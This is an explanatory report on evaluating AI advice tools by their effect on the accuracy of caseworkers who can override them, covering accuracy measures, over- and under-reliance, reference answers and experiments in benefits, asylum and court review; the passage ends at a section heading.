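# Evaluating AI recommendations by their effect on the accuracy of caseworkers who can override them

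## What changes when a caseworker sees a recommendation

Public agencies, and the charities that help people deal with them, now give many of their staff AI tools that advise on individual cases, such as whether a household may claim a deduction, what to ask someone who has applied for unemployment benefit, or what official guidance says about an asylum seeker's home country. The staff still make the final decision. A *caseworker* is anyone who advises on or decides individual cases in a public service, or in a nonprofit that helps people use one. A *recommendation*, or advice, is any AI output that the caseworker sees about a case, and an *override* is a final decision that departs from it. Evaluating such a tool means finding out whether caseworkers get more cases right with it than without it. The tool's own test score is not enough to establish this, because the client receives the caseworker's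 decision.

In an experiment reported in *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) asked Los Angeles caseworkers a question about SNAP, the US programme (formerly food stamps) that helps low-income households pay for food. The question was whether a client over 60 who receives federal disability or retirement payments can deduct the cost of transport to a medical appointment. In California she can, but the researchers note that a client who is under 60 and not legally disabled cannot.

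Suppose the caseworker isn't sure and asks a chatbot, which returns a fluent paragraph stating that travel is not a medical expense. If she accepts the answer, the client loses a deduction that the rules allow and may get less food money each month. If she remembers the rule and rejects the answer, the error doesn't affect the client. If the chatbot had been right, the client would have been helped by her accepting the answer and hurt by her rejecting it.

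### Three accuracies

*Standalone accuracy*, A, is the share of cases the AI gets right with no human involved. *Unassisted accuracy*, H, is the share caseworkers get right without seeing the AI's recommendation. *Assisted accuracy*, T, is the share they get right when they see the recommendation and may override it. The *augmentation gain*, T − H, is the number of percentage points by which accuracy improves when an agency gives caseworkers the recommendations. A affects this gain only through how caseworkers use the recommendations.

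An invented example shows how little a system's own accuracy can matter. An agency has 100 yes-or-no cases, and its caseworkers alone decide 80 correctly. It tries one system that gets 80 cases right, then a replacement that gets 90 right.

| | Right advice, followed | Right advice, overridden | Wrong advice, followed | Wrong advice, overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old system (A = 80%) | 68 | 12 | 8 | 12 | 80 |
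| Replacement (A = 90%) | 78 | 12 | 8 | 2 | 80 |

In both rows, caseworkers made 80 correct decisions, the same number as with no system. The replacement was ten points more accurate on its own, but caseworkers caught only 2 of its 10 errors, compared with 12 of the old system's 20. They also rejected 12 right answers with each system. Perhaps the remaining errors were harder to spot, or perhaps staff who had heard that the new system was better checked it less.

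For yes-or-no decisions the arithmetic fits on one line:

T = A × f + (1 − A) × c

where f is the share of right advice that caseworkers follow and c is the share of wrong advice that they override. For the old system f is 68/80 and c is 12/20; for the replacement they are 78/90 and 2/10.

Agencies keep a person in the process in the hope that the person and the system together will be more accurate than either alone. By the formula, the caseworkers would have achieved this, with 88 correct decisions, if they had followed 76 of the old system's 80 right answers and still corrected 12 of its errors. Nothing guarantees such a result, and Gosciak and colleagues concluded from their experiment that improvements in chatbot accuracy do not translate directly into improvements in human accuracy.

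### Right or wrong, followed or overridden

Each yes-or-no case falls into one of the table's four middle columns. Following right advice and overriding wrong advice both lead to a correct decision. The other two columns, following wrong advice and overriding right advice, contain the wrong decisions, and the usual names for these errors cover slightly fewer cases than the columns do.

*Over-reliance* is following a wrong recommendation on a case the caseworker would have got right alone. The caseworkers followed 8 wrong answers from the replacement system. If they would have made the same mistakes unaided, none of the 8 counts as over-reliance, because the advice failed to help those clients but did not harm them. Nobody can identify cases of over-reliance from the case files, since the files don't record what the caseworker would have decided without the advice. An evaluator has to estimate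 the number of such cases from caseworkers who did not see the advice.

*Under-reliance* is rejecting a correct recommendation and getting the case wrong. Identifying it doesn't require guessing what would have happened otherwise, because the right answer was on the screen and the final decision was wrong. When a question has one right answer, every override of right advice is under-reliance. But overriding wrong advice doesn't always correct the error, because with four or five possible answers a caseworker can replace one wrong answer with another. The number of overridden errors may therefore exceed the number of corrected ones, in which case the formula above gives too optimistic a value for T.

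Over-reliance and under-reliance describe what happens in particular cases, whereas *automation bias* and *algorithm aversion* are tendencies in people. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to automated advice without checking it enough, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to discount advice because it comes from an algorithm. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) explains that automation bias worries people who study government because agencies point to the human in the loop as the safeguard against model errors, and a human who trusts the output too readily does not provide that safeguard.

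It is often wrong to infer a caseworker's tendency to over-trust or distrust the system from a single mistake. A caseworker may check a wrong answer against the manual, misread the manual, and follow the answer. She relied on bad advice even though she checked it. Another may reject a right answer because the client's payslip seems to contradict it. He would have rejected the same answer from a colleague, so his under-reliance doesn't come from an aversion to algorithms. The same staff can also make both kinds of mistake. In the replacement row, they rejected 12 right answers and accepted 8 wrong ones, so a manager who asks whether they trust the system too much or too little may find that they do both.

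### What there is to override

The transport question has an answer, which the caseworker either passes on or doesn't. Many tools produce something other than an answer, and for those, evaluators have to define "override" before they can count overrides.

The simplest output is *an answer to a rule question*, which the caseworker must still apply to the case. GovExec's *Anthropic, Code for America pilot AI tools for SNAP eligibility support* (2026) describes the SNAP Policy Navigator, which the civic-technology nonprofit Code for America is developing with the AI company Anthropic. A caseworker types in a question, such as how a change in income affects a client's benefits, and gets a plain-language reply with sources and suggested next steps. Jana Rhyu of Code for America said the user "gets clarity on policy, not a decision on overall eligibility." A caseworker can therefore accept a correct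 answer but apply it to the wrong income figure and decide the case wrongly, so an evaluator has to choose whether to score the rule the caseworker applied or the final decision.

A risk score does not prescribe an action. Maximus' *Accuracy Assistant helps states improve the accuracy of benefit issuance*, the vendor's own description of its product, describes a tool that gives each case an error-risk profile and flags high-risk cases for staff. Suppose such scores run from 1 to 20 and a caseworker opens a full review of a case that scored 13. She followed the score if the agency's policy is to review every case scoring 10 or higher, but overrode it if reviews start at 15. Without a threshold, her decision can't be classified as either. Changing the threshold can also make an agency's override rate jump immediately, even though the scores and staff stay the same.

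*A predicted outcome* is a forecast of an event, such as a jobseeker still being out of work in a year. A caseworker may believe the forecast and still refuse the jobseeker a training place because the only course available wouldn't help them. We therefore can't tell from a record of actions alone whether a caseworker disputed the forecast or only declined the action that usually goes with it.

*A proposed decision* (approve, deny, pay this amount) is the only output that a caseworker can override in the ordinary sense, and the only one to which the four cases apply without changes.

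Newer tools also produce drafts and summaries, which are hard to classify as followed or overridden. Magesh and colleagues built a system for unemployment-insurance adjudicators in Colorado, who decide whether a person who has left a job qualifies for benefits. The system suggests topics to follow up and drafts questions to the claimant and the employer. Adjudicators kept the draft unedited 22% of the time and threw it out almost entirely 1% of the time. The rest were partial overrides, and counting each as either "followed" or "overridden" would lose most of the information. Summaries are even harder to classify, because a caseworker can correct a false statement she notices but can't correct an omission unless she has read the original.

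### Tools in use in 2026, and what the evaluations measured

US states are under pressure to adopt AI partly because a change in federal law will bring stricter work requirements and more frequent eligibility checks from 2027 to SNAP and Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* reports that some states are giving part of the extra work to AI. Some are rolling out chatbots for Medicaid questions, Florida's legislature put an AI check of SNAP eligibility into its 2027 budget, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how people submit unemployment claims. According to Code for America, Maryland has deployed an AI agent that guides residents through benefit applications. Many of these tools deal directly with applicants, and T can't be measured where no caseworker sees the output.

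Advocates quoted by Axios complain that there is little evidence of safeguards, and past failures support their concern. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Michigan's automated fraud detection accused nearly 40,000 benefit applicants of fraud, with an error rate of 93%. It also reports that agencies handled nearly half of SNAP denials in 2023 improperly or without adequate notice. A tool could therefore do much to improve decisions, so it is odd that so few agencies check whether one does.

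Among tools meant for caseworkers, the SNAP Policy Navigator has had the most publicity. Code for America (2026) announced the pilot on 8 May, with plans to add tools for reviewing documents and drafting letters to clients. It promised accurate answers drawn from verified federal, state and county policy, but gave no accuracy figure for the tool or for caseworkers who use it. Government Technology (2026) noted that the announcement set no duration for the pilot. Amanda Renteria, Code for America's chief executive, told Axios that agencies should start in small counties and watch for sharp drops in eligibility. That check would catch a large net fall in approvals, but it would miss a tool that led caseworkers to approve as many ineligible people as it led them to turn away eligible ones. Route Fifty's *Open-source AI assistant shows promise for California caseworkers’ service delivery* (2026)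 describes a smaller pilot in Riverside County, where about a dozen staff use an assistant that fills in benefit applications.

Britain has gone further with official evaluation. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) covers two tools for the officials who decide asylum claims. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other searches and summarises policy information about countries. Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, says in *Automating the hostile environment* that the search tool is now available to all asylum decision-makers. The headline results are time savings. In *Asylum*, a minister's written answer to Parliament, Norris (2026) reports that the summaries save 23 minutes per transcript (32%) and the search tool saves 37 minutes per case.

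On quality, EIN, an immigration-law information service, reports the department's finding, from a review of case outcomes, that neither tool appeared to affect decisions. That review is closer to measuring assisted accuracy than most agencies get, but it is weak evidence that the tools did no harm. Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*, a copy of another ministerial answer, lists 334 logged cases with summaries and 95 without, and 270 with the search tool and 214 without. Even if reviewers had scored every one of those cases, and about 80% of decisions had been right in each group, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly plus or minus nine percentage points for the summaries and seven for the search tool. The review could easily have missed a five-point fall in accuracy. Specialists also checked every summary before use, so the pilot could not show how decision-makers handle bad ones.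 The remaining protection is the rule, which Norris stated in a later answer, that decision-makers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim.

Citizens Advice, a British charity network, tested an AI assistant called Caddy in six local offices. According to Stanford Law School, the pilot measured the accuracy of the AI's responses, time saved, and advisers' opinions. Supervisors approved 80% of the responses, and response times fell from ten minutes to four. The 80% is an estimate of A. The listed measures do not include how often clients ended up with correct advice, compared with clients whose advisers did not have Caddy.

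Ho and colleagues audited the chatbots that US states offer to benefit claimants and called rigorous evaluation of such systems "sorely lacking". They argue that such evaluation is feasible, since the US tax agency has long evaluated its telephone help lines, including after they began to use machine assistance.

The Colorado project is an example of a proper comparison, though it used historical claims in a closed test environment rather than the live service. Magesh and colleagues had eight adjudicators draft follow-up questions with the tool in some weeks and without it in others, with the starting condition chosen at random. The agency's quality-assurance reviewers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing which had been written with the tool. Over 750 comparisons of assisted with unassisted drafts, the reviewers showed no reliable preference (p = 0.37). The tool saved an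 average of four seconds, which is indistinguishable from zero. All eight adjudicators nonetheless rated it very or somewhat useful, so an evaluation based on user satisfaction would have favoured the tool.

Reviewers preferred the drafts that adjudicators had edited to the model's raw ones, but using the model did not on average improve the adjudicators' work. If quality stands in for accuracy, T was above A and about level with H. Relying on quality is a real limitation, because the reviewers judged which questions were better to send, and nobody measured whether better questions led to more correct decisions about who should be paid.

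## Choosing the comparison and establishing the right answer

The Colorado adjudicators improved on the tool's raw drafts, but they did not do measurably better with the tool than without it. Which result matters depends on what the agency is deciding, so an evaluator has to choose the comparison before collecting data. The evaluator also has to decide what counts as a correct decision, which is often harder.

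### Better than the staff, better than the AI, or better than both

An agency can use T − H, the augmentation gain, to judge whether the tool is worth giving to its staff. T − A shows whether the staff add anything to the AI. If it is negative, the staff change more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. Subtracting the higher of H and A from T shows whether the staff and the AI are more accurate together than either is alone. Researchers call a positive result *synergy*.

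These comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same tool. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which people saw an AI's prediction for each item before giving their own answer. The AI was right 73% of the time on both of the tasks below.

| Task | H | A | T | T − H | T − A | T − better of H and A |
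|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +17 | +9 |

The AI helped people more with hotel reviews than with birds, but they would have done even better on the reviews by accepting every prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than an AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. That would explain the results on the bird task, though the experiment did not test it.

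When law or policy requires a person to make the decision, the relevant comparison is T − H, because the agency can choose between staff with the tool and staff without it but can't use the AI alone. On the hotel-review figures, it should choose the tool, which raises accuracy by 14 points. T − A is still useful for diagnosis. A value of −4 means that staff are rejecting good advice, and that better training or a better display might recover at least four points. T − A becomes the main comparison only when an agency already automates a decision and is considering adding a human reviewer.

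H has to reflect what the agency would do without the tool. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, borrow the term "bureaucratic counterfactual" for this alternative, which often consists of manual rules that prioritize certain categories of people. A caseworker without a chatbot still has the policy manual, a search box and colleagues to ask. An evaluator who takes these away will measure an H that doesn't match real working conditions, and will overstate the gain from the tool.

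H and T should also come from the same months. Liu and colleagues report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after the state adopted an algorithmic risk assessment, but they warn that such successes are hard to separate from the wider criminal-justice reform movement of the same period. A benefits office that compares this year's decisions with last year's has the same problem if it has also retrained its staff or simplified its forms.

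The agency also cannot take A from the vendor's brochure. Liu and colleagues mention a widely deployed hospital sepsis warning system that outside researchers tested. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts on 18% of all patients.

### What experiments have found

The best-known evidence on these comparisons is the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues. They combined 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. To compare results across tasks, they used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

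People with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the human or the AI was better alone (g = −0.23, interval −0.39 to −0.07). The shortfall was a little larger (g = −0.27) on tasks where participants chose from a fixed set of options, as most casework decisions require. When humans alone beat the AI alone, the pair beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a human made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a caseworker does.

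Few of those experiments involved the chatbots and drafting tools that agencies now buy, but a later synthesis does cover them. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) built AI agents that search for new experiments on generative AI and extract the numbers. The run of 26 October 2026 covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. As in that review, humans working with AI did better than humans alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of humans alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). Leaving out the outlying experiments reduced the shortfall to −0.20. The second comparison uses only 171 of the effect sizes, because most experimenters never measured the AI alone.

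The positive figure of 0.53 is open to some doubt. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, a pattern that can arise when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. The figure also combines speed, accuracy and creative quality, which are not equally important to a benefits office. AI agents extracted the data, and humans checked 30 papers at each stage, which Vaccaro and colleagues describe as a sanity check rather than a formal reliability study.

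The shortfall against the better of the two may also partly reflect how the experiments were designed. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review and found that the typical experiment was a single session of about 30 items with no practice, in which participants never learned whether their answers were right. Only 10 papers included conditions that gave such feedback. With feedback, the pair did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), and without it they did worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure was clearly different from zero, and none of the experiments varied feedback at random, so the papers that offered it may have differed in other ways. It is still plausible that feedback helps, but a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may hear nothing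 more about it unless the client appeals.

There is less evidence on professionals than these totals suggest. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found ten peer-reviewed studies comparing clinicians with and without a language model, and could pool diagnostic accuracy from only two. They estimated that clinicians with a model were right 1.59 times as often as those without, but the confidence interval ran from 0.08 to 32.74, which is compatible with almost any effect, including a large drop in accuracy.

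An agency can reasonably expect from these experiments that a tool more accurate than its staff will probably help them, but that they probably won't get the full benefit of its greater accuracy. It can't predict much more than that, because the average result is a poor forecast for any particular office. In both of the large syntheses, more than 90% of the variation between results reflected real differences between experiments rather than chance.

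### When accuracy and harm rise together

H, A and T weight all mistakes equally, but different mistakes harm different people. A household that an agency wrongly refuses goes without money for food, while the loss from a wrongful payment falls mainly on taxpayers.

Suppose an office decides 1,000 applications, first without a tool and then with one that makes its staff stricter. The agency considers a wrongful denial three times as bad as a wrongful grant.

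| | Wrongful denials | Wrongful grants | Accuracy | Weighted harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 60 | 90 | 85% | 3 × 60 + 90 = 270 |
| With the tool | 90 | 30 | 88% | 3 × 90 + 30 = 300 |

Accuracy rises by three points, but harm rises by 11%. An evaluator who reported only T − H would recommend a tool that leaves 30 more eligible households without benefits.

The weight of three is open to argument. If a wrongful denial counts w times as much as a wrongful grant, the harm is 60w + 90 without the tool and 90w + 30 with it. These are equal at w = 2, so the tool reduces harm only if a wrongful denial is less than twice as bad as a wrongful grant. An evaluator can publish that threshold and leave the value judgement to the people accountable for it.

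Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues do something similar in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* with data from a Wisconsin court, where judges decide whether to release people after arrest or require cash bail. They compared a judge's own decisions with those that a risk-scoring system would have made alone. The judge's decisions were better if an unnecessary bail demand was at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who was then arrested for a new crime. At lower ratios the data did not show which was better, and the system was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

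Agencies sometimes adopt weights for different errors without noticing. The US government judges states by a payment error rate, which adds the dollars they overpaid to the dollars they underpaid and divides by total benefits (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*). From October 2027, a state with a rate of 6% or more must pay at least 5% of its SNAP benefit costs. The rate treats a dollar overpaid and a dollar underpaid as equally bad. But auditors sample only households that receive benefits, so the rate leaves out households that the state wrongly turned away. A tool that nudged staff into refusing doubtful cases could therefore lower the rate while harming eligible households. The record of mishandled denials that Ho and colleagues describe makes this a practical concern.

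A tool that reduces errors can also take up staff time. If the tool in the example added three minutes to each case, 1,000 cases would take 50 more hours. At $40 an hour, the figure Chohlas-Wood uses for wages and benefits, getting rid of 30 errors would cost $2,000, or about $67 per error. Clients also lose time when a false alarm leads a caseworker to ask for another payslip or delays a first payment. Evaluators should report minutes and errors separately, because a combined score doesn't show whether a tool improved decisions or only made them faster.

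### A simulation of SNAP payment review

The threat of penalties has made SNAP payment review an obvious place to use AI, and Chohlas-Wood's study gives the most detailed estimate of what it might save. The study covers *preauthorization review*, in which an experienced staff member checks a case after the caseworker's preliminary decision and before any money goes out. States can't check every case, so they could use a statistical risk score to pick the ones most likely to contain an error. They could instead have a language model read every file and flag specific discrepancies, such as a wage that doesn't match the payslip, or they could do both.

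Chohlas-Wood tested risk scores alone, AI flags alone, and the two combined on federal audit records from 2024. In 27 jurisdictions the error rate started at 6% or above. Risk scores brought 25 of them below the threshold, AI flags brought 19, and the combination brought 26. Where both risk scores alone and the combination succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much reviewer time.

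The results come from a simulation in which no reviewer took part and no language model read a case file. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of the errors visible in the documents and that 80% of its flags point to real errors. Simulated reviewers spend five minutes on each flag and correct a real error 80% of the time. Without a flag, they spend ten minutes on each part of the file and have a 50% chance of finding and correcting any errors there. A false flag wastes five minutes but never leads a reviewer to change a correct payment, so the simulation leaves out over-reliance entirely.

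Chohlas-Wood varied many of these numbers, and some mattered more than others. If reviewers correct only 60% of real flagged errors, the combination succeeds in 24 jurisdictions instead of 26. If ordinary checks succeed 80% of the time, as flag checks do, the cost advantage falls from about seven times to 2.8. So a good part of the saving comes from assuming that people work better with a flag than without one, which an evaluation of a real tool would need to test. The rest comes from the assumed minutes and the better choice of what to check.

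The study is useful for deciding whether a trial is worth paying for, but its simulation contains no evidence about T. Chohlas-Wood acknowledges this gap and recommends comparing AI flags with human assessments first, then running pilots that measure how accurately and quickly reviewers resolve the flags.

### Reference answers for rules, judgements and predictions

To calculate H, A or T, an evaluator needs a *reference answer* for each case, which is the answer that counts as correct when scoring decisions. How to obtain one depends on the kind of decision.

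*When a rule determines the right answer*, as with the medical-transport question in Los Angeles, experts can look it up. Two experts should answer separately, using the manual but without seeing the AI's recommendation or the caseworker's decision. A third person, ideally from the office that writes the policy, should resolve any disagreement. The accuracy test should exclude any case for which the policy office can't say what the rule requires.

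Establishing the right answer for a whole case takes more than a manual, because the facts on file may be wrong. SNAP's quality-control reviews are a good model. Each month state staff draw a random sample of households receiving benefits. Auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again, gather new information and work out what each household should have received. In the 2024 financial year, they counted a payment as an error only if it differed from the correct amount by more than $56. They also record where the mistake arose and why, for example that the agency disregarded something the client had reported.

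That record of causes helps separate errors the caseworker could have caught from those she could not. If a client never mentions a second job, the auditors will find that the payment was wrong, but the caseworker decided correctly on the information she had, and no tool reading the same file could have detected the error. An evaluator should score against the facts to measure how much money was paid in error, but against what the file could have shown to measure whether a tool improves caseworkers' decisions, or at least report the hidden errors separately, since they lower both H and T.

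Public audit data are also incomplete. The SNAP files that the federal government releases leave out households that received benefits but were found to be ineligible. Error rates calculated from these files were lower than the official ones in 52 of 53 jurisdictions. An evaluator could use the files to test whether staff get the benefit amount right, but not whether they correctly decide who qualifies.

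Where the rules leave room for judgement, such as whether a claimant had good cause to leave a job, one expert's opinion is not enough and a panel is better. If three people each decide 80% of yes-or-no cases correctly and make their mistakes independently, their majority will be right about 90% of the time, and with five people this rises to 94%. Real panels do worse, because colleagues who trained under the same supervisor tend to make the same mistakes.

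The evaluator should keep each panel member's vote as well as the panel's verdict. When five experienced people split three to two on a file, a caseworker who sides with the two hasn't clearly made an error. It is more honest to report accuracy on the cases where the panel largely agreed, and to report results on the rest as agreement with the majority.

The natural reference answer for a prediction is what later happened. If a system forecasts that a jobseeker will still be out of work in a year, the agency can wait a year and check. But agencies intervene in the meantime, often because of the forecast, and this can change the outcome.

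### When decisions shape the answers

Suppose a system flags 100 jobseekers as likely to be out of work in a year, and 70 of them would be without help. The agency gives all 100 intensive training, and a year later only 50 are out of work. The forecast would have been right for 70 of them without the training, but it is only 50% accurate when checked against the recorded outcomes, because the training helped. This is one reason Liu and colleagues argue for treating a prediction as part of an intervention rather than as a guess to check against the record.

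A fairer reference answer is what would have happened had the agency done nothing. Ben-Michael and colleagues use this standard in the bail study, where a decision to require bail is correct if the person would have offended after a simple release. They acknowledge that the standard considers the outcome of only one choice, while the right decision may depend on the outcomes of both. For example, it would count training as the right decision for a jobseeker who would stay unemployed without it, even if they would also stay unemployed with it and the place would be wasted.

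Using past decisions as the reference answers makes the evaluation circular, though evaluators are tempted to do it because waiting for outcomes is slow. If an office has spent years refusing a transport deduction to clients who were entitled to it, the refusal will count as correct, and a tool will score better by repeating the mistake than by recommending the deduction. T will rise whenever the recommendations bring caseworkers' decisions closer to past ones.

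Liu and colleagues describe existing decisions as a mixture of policy, priority categories and individual discretion. They cite Johnson and Zhang's research on housing vouchers, where the priority categories reflected local ties, health needs and old ideas about which poor people deserve help. A model that predicts such decisions has learned this mixture, and its score can't show whether the mixture was good. The same circularity arises when experts see the AI's answer before writing the reference answer, because the AI's answer then influences the standard used to score it.

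Even real outcomes may be available only for cases that were decided one way, which is called the *selective labels* problem. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 people and 14 of them offend again. The judge was right about the other 56, but nobody knows how many of the 30 who stayed in jail would have offended, so the judge made between 56 and 86 correct decisions. The evaluator can't safely assume that the 30 would have behaved like the 70, because the judge may have held them for reasons that don't appear in any file.

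Benefits agencies face their own versions of this problem. They discover fraud only in the claims they investigate, and appeals reveal wrongful denials but hardly ever wrongful grants, because few people appeal decisions in their favour. For decisions that rest on rules, a fairly simple solution is to investigate a random sample of both approvals and denials with equal care. The problem is harder to solve for predictions, but Ben-Michael and colleagues prove that randomising which cases come with a recommendation is enough to estimate T − H even when neither T nor H can be calculated.

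### Errors in the reference answers

Reference answers contain mistakes however carefully people prepare them. Suppose a share e of the answers to yes-or-no questions is wrong, and the mistakes have nothing to do with who found which cases difficult. A correct decision then scores as correct with probability 1 − e. A wrong decision scores as correct with probability e, because it matches the wrong reference answer. For a true accuracy a,

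measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

The single e at the start is the same for assisted and unassisted staff, so it disappears on subtraction and leaves

measured gain = (T − H) × (1 − 2e)

If the true values of H and T are 70% and 80%, and 5% of the reference answers are wrong, the evaluator will measure 68% and 77%, so a true gain of 10 points appears as 9. At an error rate of 10% it appears as 8, and at 25% as 5. The measured gain shrinks less when there are more possible answers, because a caseworker's mistake is less likely to match a mistake in the reference answer. With four options and mistakes spread evenly among them, a 5% error rate makes the 10-point gain appear as about 9.3.

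A smaller measured difference is also harder to tell from chance. The number of cases required grows roughly with the square of the factor by which the difference shrinks. If 5% of the yes-or-no reference answers are wrong, the evaluation needs about 23% more cases, and if 10% are wrong, it needs about 56% more. It may be cheaper to pay for better answers. To estimate the error rate, the evaluator can have two experts answer the same random sample separately. If both err equally often and independently, and they disagree on 10% of the cases, each is wrong on about 5%.

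This arithmetic assumes that mistakes in the reference answers are unrelated to the AI's mistakes. When they are related, the measured gain can be too large, or can appear where there is none. Suppose 5 of 100 reference answers are wrong and the AI made the same 5 mistakes, perhaps because both relied on an outdated manual. On those 5 cases, unassisted caseworkers get 4 right, while assisted caseworkers follow the AI and get 1 right. On the other 95, unassisted caseworkers get 76 right and assisted caseworkers 79. Both groups have decided 80 cases correctly, but scored against the faulty answers, the unassisted group gets 77 and the assisted group 83, so the agency reports a false six-point improvement.

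## Testing caseworkers on cases with known answers

An evaluator can estimate H and T in a few weeks by giving caseworkers test cases with known answers, showing the AI's recommendations to only some of the caseworkers, and marking the results. No client loses money if a caseworker gets a test case wrong, and the test can include situations that an office meets only a few times a year. The method sacrifices some realism, depending on the cases, the advice, the participants and the other tools they may use.

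Gosciak and colleagues (2026) tested 125 nonprofit caseworkers in Los Angeles on SNAP questions and set in advance how often the chatbot's suggestions would be right. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) tested 66 law students on real court files and showed some of them a working AI tool's actual recommendations.

The files came from lawsuits over consumer debt. When a company that buys unpaid debts sues someone who doesn't respond, it can ask the court for a *default judgment*, a win without a trial. Only 6% of people sued over debts in the Los Angeles Superior Court respond, so the court's staff are often the only check on whether the company has proved its case. They review as many as 30,000 of these requests a year and spend about four minutes on each.

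### Choosing the cases and checking the answers

Gosciak and colleagues chose difficult questions. They used federal audit records for 2017 to 2022 to identify common kinds of agency error, such as ignoring information a client had reported, and had GPT-4 write questions about these errors. Quality-control auditors from two states revised the questions, and at least two auditors confirmed each answer. This produced 770 questions with four or five options each. The test used 89 of them, and each caseworker answered 45.

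Hard questions leave room for a tool to help, but they also lower H. The caseworkers reported that only about half the questions resembled their day-to-day work, and guessing would have produced a score of 20% to 25%. The unassisted score of 49% therefore does not estimate the share of clients who get good advice in Los Angeles.

Experts can misjudge which questions caseworkers will find hard. The auditors had labelled each question easy, medium or hard, but about half the labels changed when the researchers re-sorted the questions by how well unassisted caseworkers had answered them. An evaluator who wants a balanced mix of difficulty should try the questions on a few caseworkers first.

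Worledge and colleagues sampled real files at random and ended up with 188, averaging about 55 pages each. They used 20 to build the tool and the other 168 to test it. Keeping the two sets apart matters because developers who adjust a tool until it gets the test cases right will report an A that it can't reach on new cases.

A random sample reflects the usual mix of cases, but it contains few serious defects. In each arm of the experiment, only 11 of 204 reviews concerned a file with a defect that should have ruled out a judgment. To estimate the share of such files that reviewers catch, to within ten percentage points, an evaluator would need about 60 of these reviews, and therefore over 1,100 randomly sampled reviews. Adding defective files on purpose requires fewer reviews. The evaluator can then report accuracy separately for defective and sound files, and weight the two figures by how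 common each kind is in the real caseload.

To produce the reference answers, three law students separately judged whether each file met seven legal requirements, and the majority decided. They followed guidelines that the researchers had written with the court's judges and attorneys. Before the majority vote, the students agreed on 88% to 100% of files, depending on the requirement. Those figures look better than they are. Nearly every file met most of the requirements, and two people who pass almost everything will usually agree. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

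κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The students agreed on 92% of files for the requirement concerning the charge-off balance, the amount owed when the original lender wrote off the debt. Chance would have produced agreement on about 84%, so κ was only 0.08/0.16, or 0.50. Across the five requirements where anyone found a defect, κ ranged from 0.50 to 0.77, which is conventionally considered moderate to substantial agreement.

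If the students made mistakes independently, 92% agreement implies that the majority of three was wrong on only about 0.5% of files. But all three had learned the same guidelines, so they may have made the same mistakes, and the participants in the experiment, who were also law students, may have made them too. An experienced court attorney could test for shared mistakes by checking a sample of the answers.

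Reference answers can also change after the results are known. *AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), the May version of the same study, reported a relative gain in accuracy of 5.6%, based on 180 test files and 217 reviews per arm. The researchers then dropped some files and revised some answers, and the July version reports 6.0%. The difference is small, and they had good reasons for the changes (two of the dropped files, for instance, didn't involve debt buyers). Still, anyone who corrects answers after seeing the results can unintentionally bias the results. An evaluator should settle the answers before scoring and, if a later correction is unavoidable, publish the results with both the original and the corrected answers.

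### Preparing the advice

An evaluator can show caseworkers the tool's real output or advice prepared in advance. Gosciak and colleagues prepared theirs by putting each question to two OpenAI models many times and collecting the right and wrong replies. With the auditors, they then chose the most helpful correct reply and, where they could find one, the most plausible wrong reply. For questions with both, they could show caseworkers either good or bad advice.

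The researchers found usable wrong replies for only 35 of the 89 questions, so each caseworker could see at most 21 wrong suggestions out of 45. The simulated chatbots therefore had ten levels of accuracy, from 53% to 100%. Because the researchers assigned these levels at random, they could attribute differences in T between the groups to differences in A. An agency that replaces its chatbot can still use the results by looking up the level that matches the new chatbot's accuracy.

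But the researchers choose when and where a prepared chatbot makes mistakes. Caseworkers who saw only one wrong suggestion got it at question 43 or 44, after more than 40 correct ones, so their scores can't show what happens when a tool makes a mistake soon after caseworkers start using it. The suggestions also came without the policy citations that many real tools provide.

Worledge and colleagues built a tool, the Default Assistant, using OpenAI's GPT-4.1. For each requirement, it finds the relevant pages, copies out quotations, checks that they appear in the file, and then recommends "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" with links to the quoted passages. Reviewers saw the tool's real mistakes where it made them, but the experiment covers only one level of A, about 93%. Newer models would probably do better, but the court can't tell from these results how much of that improvement would carry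 over to its decisions.

### Assigning caseworkers and deciding what else they may use

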